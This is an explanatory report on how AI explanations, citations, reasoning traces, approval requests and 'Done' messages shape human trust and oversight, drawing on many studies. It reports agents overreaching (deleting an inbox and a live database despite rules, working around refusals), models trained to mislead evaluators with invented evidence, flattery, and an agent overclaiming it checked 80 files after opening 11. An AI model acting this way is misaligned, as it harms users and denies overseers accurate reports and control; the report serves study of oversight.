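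The verdict "This is TRUE" on a false headline, with no explanation, raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. The verdict "This is FALSE" on a true headline lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Explanations for wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than explanations for correct ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that many people had already rated the headlines roughly correctly, so explanations for correct verdicts had less to change.

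Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who thought they knew a lot about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation, even if true, would not have established the verdict. For example, one explanation supported a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour, which would not show that anyone had announced the event.

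The researchers had told GPT-3 to argue for the wrong verdict and then selected the most relevant and coherent results. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive a false explanation can be, but not how often an ordinary assistant produces one that good.

### Citations

A citation lets a reader check a claim against its source. It can also persuade a reader who never opens the source, because people expect a writer who names a source to have read it.

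Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, by as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The researchers measured trust by asking people to rate the results, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have acted on them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust, but trust was lower when people checked the citations.

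The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, were real, relevant and mostly accurate links, so anyone who opened them was likely to find the right answer. When an answer had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and then answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they opened none. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. They could only treat a source as a sign of quality, and several participants wrote that seeing links made an answer more credible.

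Votes on AI answers show the same contrast between people who check and people who don't. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from AI systems that search the web and voted for the better one. The paper reports that more citations made an answer more likely to win, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes). *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers voting on a similar site for scientific questions clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text.

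*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these scientific comparisons, in which 102 researchers had access to the cited papers. An answer with many more citations than its rival (a difference of one standard deviation) was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a greater variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These effects are small, but they suggest that readers who know the field and can open the papers do not simply reward a long list of references.

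### Technical vocabulary and precise numbers

Technical terms could make a claim convincing because experts use them, and because readers can't find a mistake in a sentence they don't understand. The evidence is indirect, since experiments on explanations usually change the vocabulary along with everything else. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and structure, and accepted some well-written wrong answers. The tasks and scoring methods changed between rounds, so the study can't separate the effect of technical terms from that of tiredness or difficulty.

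A precise number suggests that somebody measured something. "You have overpaid by $83.88" sounds like the result of a calculation, while "You have overpaid by about $80" could be a guess. A language model can produce either without calculating anything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a training experiment in which a model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented figures for the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." This is a single case, not a controlled comparison of precise and vague figures.

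Precise numbers can also expose a mistake. Theta's readers could catch the error about Brazil and South America by dividing one population by the other. Theta also wrongly answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but its explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. If the explanations had used only words such as "most" and "a great deal", readers would have had nothing to compare.

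### Visible reasoning steps

Many current models generate a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, which usually makes the answer more accurate. Some companies show users the trace, and others show a summary. But the trace is not a reliable record of how the model produced the answer, and a trace that looks sensible can end in a wrong answer.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem like a thinker that people could hand a judgment over to. It adds that people would defer to the system only if it also seemed to know more than they do, since they don't defer to every human thinker either.

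Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces on high-school graduates, who could follow the subject but probably not solve the problems. The participants saw eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

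| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". With traces, however, people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is a more favourable result than that conclusion suggests. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, and by a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a difference this large. The experiment is too small to settle which kinds of explanation are informative.

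People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found its trace helpful for understanding how it had reached that answer, and 36% of the time when they found the trace unhelpful. But their judgments were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A muddled trace may therefore have been a useful warning. People most often found the one-sided explanations helpful (83% of the time, compared with 57% for traces), although a separate model had written those explanations after the answer was fixed.

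*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which people had information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI more often when they could see its reasoning, 81% of the time with a brief version and 82% with a long one, compared with 77% with none. The reasoning could not have taken their information into account, so it gave them little reason to set that information aside.

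Readers also miss many flaws in reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, with step-by-step reasoning that the researchers had sometimes altered. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people reported one if the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% if it included an invented detail, and only 39% if it left out a necessary step. When nothing was wrong, 16% still reported an error. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not significantly change how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it. Since the question invited people to look for errors, they may notice even fewer in ordinary use.

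### What training on approval rewards

Developers use people's judgments to train models, as with the raters who marked down hedged answers. If raters approve some wrong outputs, a model can gain approval without becoming more accurate:

approval rate = (share correct × approval of correct outputs) + (share wrong × approval of wrong outputs).

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5%. If training makes 60% of the outputs correct, approval rises to 66%. If training instead makes the wrong outputs convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. Both changes raise the approval rate, which doesn't show which one occurred, so training can produce either.

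Wen and colleagues tried to measure this in 2024 with small, now obsolete models. One kind of model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers used an automatic score in place of human approval during training. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

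| Task and training score | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, score based on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, score based on general chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, score based on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy hardly changed, but people made more mistakes when judging their answers. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the student evaluators wrote.

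The story results now look much weaker as evidence about normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the automatic score did not depend on the story. The model also received too little of each story to work out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so it had almost no opportunity to learn to be right, though it could still learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong its effect is in practice.

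Later evidence suggests that this incentive exists but does less to establish its size. If a developer trained a model on votes like those in *Search Arena*, the model would be rewarded nearly as much for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Replacing human raters with language models might not help. Hou and colleagues found that four language-model judges favoured a variety of sources by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the human researchers, although the models could not open the sources. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research showing that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become unreliably flattering. Flattery, like false detail, can win approval without making an answer more accurate.

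### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations do not always make people trust an AI more. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations of a software agent's behaviour lowered people's trust compared with no explanation, even though the agent was trustworthy. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex.

Explanations can also improve people's judgment without changing their trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans GPT-4o had written for a robot to move balls between rooms. Half the plans were wrong. On average, people judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them. The difference was statistically significant, but their trust in the planner stayed about the same.

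However, the researchers wrote these explanations themselves and included the true verdict. In one, for example, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never took ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. People saw this before they decided, whereas without explanations they learned the verdict only afterwards. The improvement may therefore come mostly from being told the answer, and an AI explaining its own faulty plan would probably not point out the fault.

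The explanation was also easy to check. To confirm that a plan never moves ball 4, a reader only has to look for ball 4 in the plan. Without the explanation, the reader would have to track every ball and the robot through every step. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that the value of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to use.

An explanation can help the user by making a claim quicker to check, even if it doesn't make the claim more believable. Suppose the assistant is wrong about duplicate subscriptions 3% of the time, an error would cost the user $20, and a check finds 80% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.03 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.48. Under the cost-of-checking rule, the check isn't worth it if the user has to search through a year of payments, which takes a dollar's worth of time. The check is worth it if the assistant names two lines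 on the March statement, because looking at them takes 20 cents' worth of time.

This also explains much of the difference between the experiments. Theta's readers could catch the error about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. People who opened its sources spent about two minutes on a question instead of one, and most people never opened them. For the entrance-exam problems, checking a page of physics could be as hard as solving the problem, so many readers could only judge whether the explanation sounded right.

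Making evidence easier to check does not guarantee that people will use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an AI's answer about scientific papers with evidence from those papers. People trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." These correlations were modest, but they suggest that people who trust an AI too much may be the least likely to look at the evidence.

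An easy check can also confirm a detail without confirming the claim. The two charges may both be on the March statement, but one could pay for an account that the user's mother uses in another city. The user would find both charges where the assistant said they were, even though its explanation left out the mother's account.

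## Approval requests and what a yes is worth

Once the user believes they are paying twice, the assistant asks, "I will cancel the duplicate subscription; nothing else is affected. Approve?" Suppose the user approves, but their mother was watching films on that account. The company behind the assistant may later cite the approval as proof that the user wanted the account cancelled, but it is good proof only if the approval was informed.

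### What makes an approval informed

An approval is informed if the description matches the action and the user understands the consequence and can realistically refuse. The subscription request could fail any of these conditions.

The description in an approval request doesn't match the action if the tool call contains a different account's identifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a similar example, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of shared computers. The agent picked the program with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. An approval request that read "I will cancel your job" would have sounded right to the user.

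An approval can also permit more than the description mentions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that is answering a customer's question and asks to search some files for prices. The user, tired of requests, chooses "Always Allow". That permission covers every use of the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without asking, then send what it finds using an email tool the user has also allowed. Similarly, a user who chose "Always Allow" for the cancellation tool would have approved every later cancellation without seeing their descriptions.

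To grasp the consequence, the user needs to know about any effect that would change their decision, but doesn't need to understand the provider's software. For the subscription, that includes who else uses the account, whether those people's saved films will disappear, and whether the user can restore the account afterwards. The request doesn't mention restoring it. The user may be the only one who could know about the mother, and would probably think of her if the request gave the email address on the account, but the word "duplicate" gives them no reason to.

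Refusing is a realistic choice if it works and doesn't cause the user too much trouble. If a refusal makes the assistant drop the rest of the evening's work, or ask again every few minutes, many people will approve just so they can continue. A refusal can also be unclear. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Developers often design agents to look for another way after a refusal, and this can be the right response. But a user who refuses the cancellation might mean "not that account" or "don't cancel anything", and a "Refuse" button doesn't show which. An assistant that assumed the first meaning might cancel the other subscription.

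### Instructions and enforced limits

All of this assumes that the agent waits for an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in a single call, despite written rules against destructive operations.

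An instruction like "confirm before acting" makes the model more likely to ask for approval, but the model can still make a tool call without asking. A developer can enforce approval by having the application hold each deletion until the user presses a button, so that nothing the model writes can release the call. The experiments that follow use enforced approval requests, so they measure how well people use a working control.

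### A simulated day with an agent

Yan tested whether people refuse actions they never asked for. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of mail, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

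The experiment compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model screened the actions first. It let eight of the required actions run and left ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

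| | User decides everything | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they stopped 20 percentage points less than people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than people with the screening model. Only the first difference remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three designs, with 94.1% going ahead when users decided everything.

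The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules led to approval requests for 199 cases of overreach, and participants approved 133. Another 15 cases ran automatically because the participant had allowed that kind of action in advance. For private information, "Never" would have stopped both cases of overreach without blocking any required action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed careful.

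The next table shows how often people approved each case of overreach when the assistant asked them.

| Overreach | User decides everything | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
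| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column is not fully comparable with the others. Participants who chose "Never" for a category did not see its requests, so the people who did see them may have been more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach in the own-rules group went ahead even with the automatic refusals counted. Yan's data don't show the reason, but people who have set rules may feel that they have already been careful.

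Participants under the screening model knew from their instructions that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, so every request was a mild warning. Seven of their ten requests were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided everything. Surprisingly, they still refused overreach slightly less often than that group, so fewer requests did not lead to more refusals, at least in this short session.

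Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, even though more unrequested actions went ahead for the people who set their own rules. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a user's approvals are keeping an agent within bounds.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan classified actions by whether the assigned task required them, so someone who never asked for a call to the airport may still be glad of it. But some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should do various things on its own, ask first, or never do them. People in the own-rules group later approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said an assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or paid less attention.

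The study took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after months of requests. Its setup could also have biased the results in either direction. No real money, messages or files were involved, and a lounge pass that costs nothing is easy to approve. But people who had just read that their job was to supervise an assistant may have been more watchful than they would be at home. Of the 35 people in the own-rules group, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The descriptions accurately stated the amount, recipient or data in plain words. Real approval requests can be wrong or vague, which would leave users with less to judge by.

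### Sensitivity and the lean towards approval

A 40% approval rate for overreach could mean that users can't recognize it, or that they recognize it but are reluctant to refuse. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory. In this model, every action arouses some suspicion, and the user refuses when the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for required actions and another, with a higher average, for overreach.

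The calculation uses the two refusal rates of the people who decided everything, 59.6% for overreach and 5.9% for required actions. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) = 0.24 − (−1.56) = 1.8.

A sensitivity of zero would mean that users could not tell overreach from required actions. At 1.8, a randomly chosen case of overreach seems more suspicious than a randomly chosen required action about 90% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.90. Yan's participants could recognize most overreach. By comparison, people who judged AI answers from their explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of about 0.6.

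The position of the threshold shows how willing they were to refuse:

c = −½ × [z(0.596) + z(0.059)] = −½ × (0.24 − 1.56) = 0.66.

A value of zero would mean a threshold halfway between the two curves. A positive value means that users needed more suspicion than that before they refused, so they leaned towards approval. With the same sensitivity and a halfway threshold, they would have refused 82% of overreach, but also 18% of required actions.

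This lean isn't necessarily unreasonable. On average, each participant wrongly approved 2.8 actions and wrongly refused 0.6, a total of about 3.5 mistakes. With the halfway threshold, they would have wrongly approved 1.3 and wrongly refused 2.0, a total of 3.3. The best threshold depends on how common overreach is and what each kind of mistake costs. A user should refuse when

Refusing a suspicious approval request does less expected harm than approving it when the following holds: (how much more typical the suspicion is of overreach than of a required action) > (number of requests for required actions ÷ number that overreach) × (harm of a wrong refusal ÷ harm of a wrong approval).

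At the participants' threshold, the left side was about 3.3. With 11 required actions to seven cases of overreach, that threshold suits someone who considers a wrong refusal about twice as bad as a wrong approval. Overreach is probably much rarer in everyday use. If it made up one action in 50, the same threshold would suit someone who considers a wrong approval about 15 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That may be about right for a $12 insurance policy, but it is too lenient for an action that could destroy the only copies of a family's photographs. The participants who decided everything approved the permanent deletion as often as the insurance (12 of 34 in both cases), so they showed no sign of being stricter when an action was irreversible.

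These users approved 40.4% of overreach and 94.1% of required actions, so their approval multiplies the odds that an action is overreach by 0.404 ÷ 0.941, or 0.43. If 2% of proposed actions are overreach, about 0.9% of approved ones are, so a yes from these users would cut the risk of overreach by a little more than half.

The calculation treats 34 people and seven very different actions as if they were alike. The call to the airport accounts for 30 of the 96 approvals, and without it, sensitivity rises to 2.0. The calculation also applies only to overreach that is visible in the description.

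### Plans that look right

Yan's participants could tell from the request that the agent was overreaching, because they knew nobody had asked for a lounge pass. It is harder to spot a flaw in how an agent will carry out a task the user wants. In He and colleagues' experiment with simulated everyday tasks, participants read the agent's step-by-step plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with good ones. The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who could not change anything, and how often the agent then succeeded.

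| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust ranged only from 79% to 94%, while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request.

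A second group also could not edit the plan, but supervised each step as the agent carried it out. Averaged over both groups, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the good ones, so their sensitivity to the difference was zero by the signal-detection formula.

Step-by-step supervision raised the share of correct results for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%. The agent showed its choice before acting on it, so people could have compared the itinerary with the request, but most still ended up with a wrong result.

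The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models would make far fewer of these errors. Participants also gave an opinion on the plans but did not have to authorize them. The flaw in the currency plan was easy to overlook because it broke a rule that participants had learned only minutes earlier in a tutorial. But flaws in many real requests are also easy to overlook, because a user can understand every word of "I will cancel the duplicate subscription" without knowing how the software will carry it out.

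### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests, a figure it mentions while describing approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite the figure as a sign of this fatigue.

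The figure alone can't show that users are inattentive, because it doesn't separate requests that deserved approval from those that did not. Suppose that programmers behave exactly like the participants who decided everything in Yan's simulation, and that 2% of requests are overreach. Their approval rate would be

0.98 × 94.1% + 0.02 × 40.4% = 93.0%.

These users would stop about 60% of the overreach. Users who refused one in 14 requests at random, without reading them, would also approve 93%, but they would stop only 7% of the overreach. If every request were harmless, a 93% approval rate would mean that users refused too often.

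Anthropic's article has some evidence that dangerous requests are rare and that users catch some of them. The company collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, to test an automatic reviewer. It says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. Some of the cases were found because an employee had refused the action.

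To find out whether users are paying attention, a researcher would need separate approval rates for wanted and unwanted actions. Users could later review a sample of their requests carefully and say which ones they would refuse. The tool could also occasionally show a harmless test request that any attentive user should refuse. Reading times would help too, since a user who spends one second on a spelling correction and one second on the deletion of a database is probably reading neither request. To show that repetition causes the problem, the researcher would also need to find that the same people approve more unwanted actions later in a session than earlier, when the requests have not changed.

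### Habituation

Besides the 93% figure, earlier security research gives good reason to expect fatigue. Long before AI agents existed, security researchers observed habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to browser warnings and other security messages can reduce people's attention, and that a warning's design affects how people respond. Studies of Android permission requests found that users paid limited attention to them and had a limited understanding of them.

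Approval requests may encourage habituation even more than warnings do. A security warning is meant to appear only when something may be wrong, but a tool that asks before every change will mostly ask about harmless ones. Each request also takes more thought than a phone permission, which covers something fixed, such as access to the camera. An agent asks to run a command it has just written, so the user has to judge both what the command does and whether it fits the task.

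Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

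Many practitioners said they adjusted their scrutiny to the risk. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Majorities said they would never grant access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%). Dividing attention this way follows the cost-of-checking rule, but it depends on noticing which requests are risky, and someone who skims may not notice.

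These answers describe what people believe they do. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Similarly, 59% said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, yet in Yan's simulation, between 35% and 74% of people, depending on the design, approved a request to read private messages they had not asked the assistant to access. The results aren't directly comparable, because Yan excluded software workers and the simulated messages weren't real. But people's answers about permissions in general may not predict what they will approve during a task. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people decided in advance what data an assistant could share, and they often allowed too much or too little.

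If repeated approvals partly reflect fatigue, they are weak evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers against treating a run of approvals as a lasting preference. A tool that stopped asking about cancellations after ten approvals might be learning from requests the user never read.

### Whether the person who approved is responsible

When an approved action turns out badly, the company that supplied the agent can argue that the user is responsible. The argument depends on four premises:

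1. The user approved the action.
2. The user knew what it would do, or could easily have found out.
3. The user was free to refuse.
4. Someone who approves an action under these conditions is responsible for the result, and the supplier of the agent is not.

Users approve a description of an action, so they have approved the action itself only if the description matches it. If the assistant asks to cancel "the duplicate subscription" but its tool call contains the identifier of the family's phone contract, the user has not approved cancelling the phone contract. A user who chose "Always Allow" while the agent was looking for prices has not approved a search of their private files either. Anthropic found similar mistakes in its automatic reviewer, which treated loosely related remarks as consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a forced upload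 that can overwrite a project's history.

Whether the user could easily have found out depends on how much effort checking took. If one click on the account page would have shown the mother's profile, a user who skipped it with years of saved films at stake was careless. But if no page showed which account the tool call referred to, being careful would not have helped. The frequency of requests also matters, because a person can examine one request a day thoroughly but not one every ten seconds. The supplier decides how often the agent requests approval.

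Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses the risk that people who oversee AI may approve too readily. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system. Being aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee that an overseer can resist it, however. Li and colleagues write that rigorous oversight becomes mandatory in August 2026, which was the original Act's date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An assistant that manages a household's subscriptions would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

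Even when an approval request includes a button to refuse, users have little control over the outcome if refusing means giving up the whole task or if the agent works around their refusal. But someone who approves out of impatience, when refusing would have taken a few seconds, was free to refuse.

Even if the first three premises are true, the supplier could still be responsible, because two parties can be at fault for the same loss, as when a driver speeds in a car with defective brakes. The supplier wrote the software that produced the description, chose what it would leave out, and could foresee that some users would approve without reading. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a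 car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An approval button can put a user in that position. Yan's participants felt in control even when much of the overreach went ahead, so users might also accept blame they don't deserve.

Users should arguably still be responsible for some approvals. Only the user knows that their mother has been using the second account, and the supplier can't reasonably be expected to cover losses caused by facts the user kept to themselves. Users would also have less reason to read the requests if suppliers had to pay for every approval that a user regretted. It would be sensible to assign each loss to whoever could have prevented it most easily. That would usually be the supplier when the tool call contains the wrong identifier, and the user when the request clearly named the mother's account.

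The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June, would prevent suppliers from using consent to escape some of their duties. It covers agents that a user authorizes to act on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. An agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or in a way that would cause them reasonably foreseeable harm. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions, which the user could ask to see. Suppliers could not remove these duties by contract, by terms of service or "by any form of user consent". If the film service were large enough to be covered, a supplier whose assistant had carelessly cancelled the wrong account could not defend itself by saying that the user had pressed "Approve".

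Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to U.S. Senate records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced version keeps duties that users can't waive but doesn't specify when an agent's actions legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected. The Federal Trade Commission could penalize a supplier that broke its duties, but the bill doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel or the supplier would pay for the room.

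Another proposal, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts say existing US law may not cover agents that go rogue.

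## Reports that an action is done

After the user presses "Approve", the assistant writes "Done." The user can believe the message or check the provider's account page. The page would show whether the action was done, but checking takes time, and the message makes it seem unnecessary.

Some of these messages are false. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to check each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them.

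### False success, overclaiming and omission

A completion report is a false success if the state of the system contradicts it, for instance when the assistant writes "Done" but the subscription it was asked to cancel is still active. It is an overclaim if it describes work that the assistant's record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. It is an omission if it states nothing false but does not mention that some of the work was not done.

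Suppose the user asks the assistant to go through twelve monthly statements and cancel any duplicate subscription, and there is exactly one duplicate.

| What happened | What the assistant reports | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|
| It opened nine statements and cancelled the duplicate. | "I checked all twelve statements and cancelled the duplicate." | Overclaim |
| It opened nine statements and cancelled the duplicate. | "I have cancelled the duplicate." | Omission |
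| It opened all twelve. The provider's website confirmed the cancellation but never carried it out. | "I checked all twelve statements and cancelled the duplicate." | False success |
| It opened nine statements and found nothing, because the duplicate was on one of the other three. | "I checked all twelve statements and there are no duplicates." | Overclaim and false success |

The overclaim in the first row did no harm because the unopened statements happened to contain no duplicate. The false success in the third row matches everything in the assistant's log, so it could be detected only by checking the account page.

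An overclaim differs from what researchers call a hallucination, which is an invented fact such as a court case that never took place. Someone has to look outside the conversation to expose an invented case, but the evidence against an overclaim is the list of files the model opened, which is already in the text it is continuing.

Researchers can count overclaims by comparing the model's report with the record, without deciding whether each one is a lie. To lie, a speaker must believe a statement is false and mean to deceive, and both are hard to establish about a language model. Similarly, a clerk who ticks off a shelf they never searched has made a false entry, whether they forgot the shelf or skipped it on purpose.

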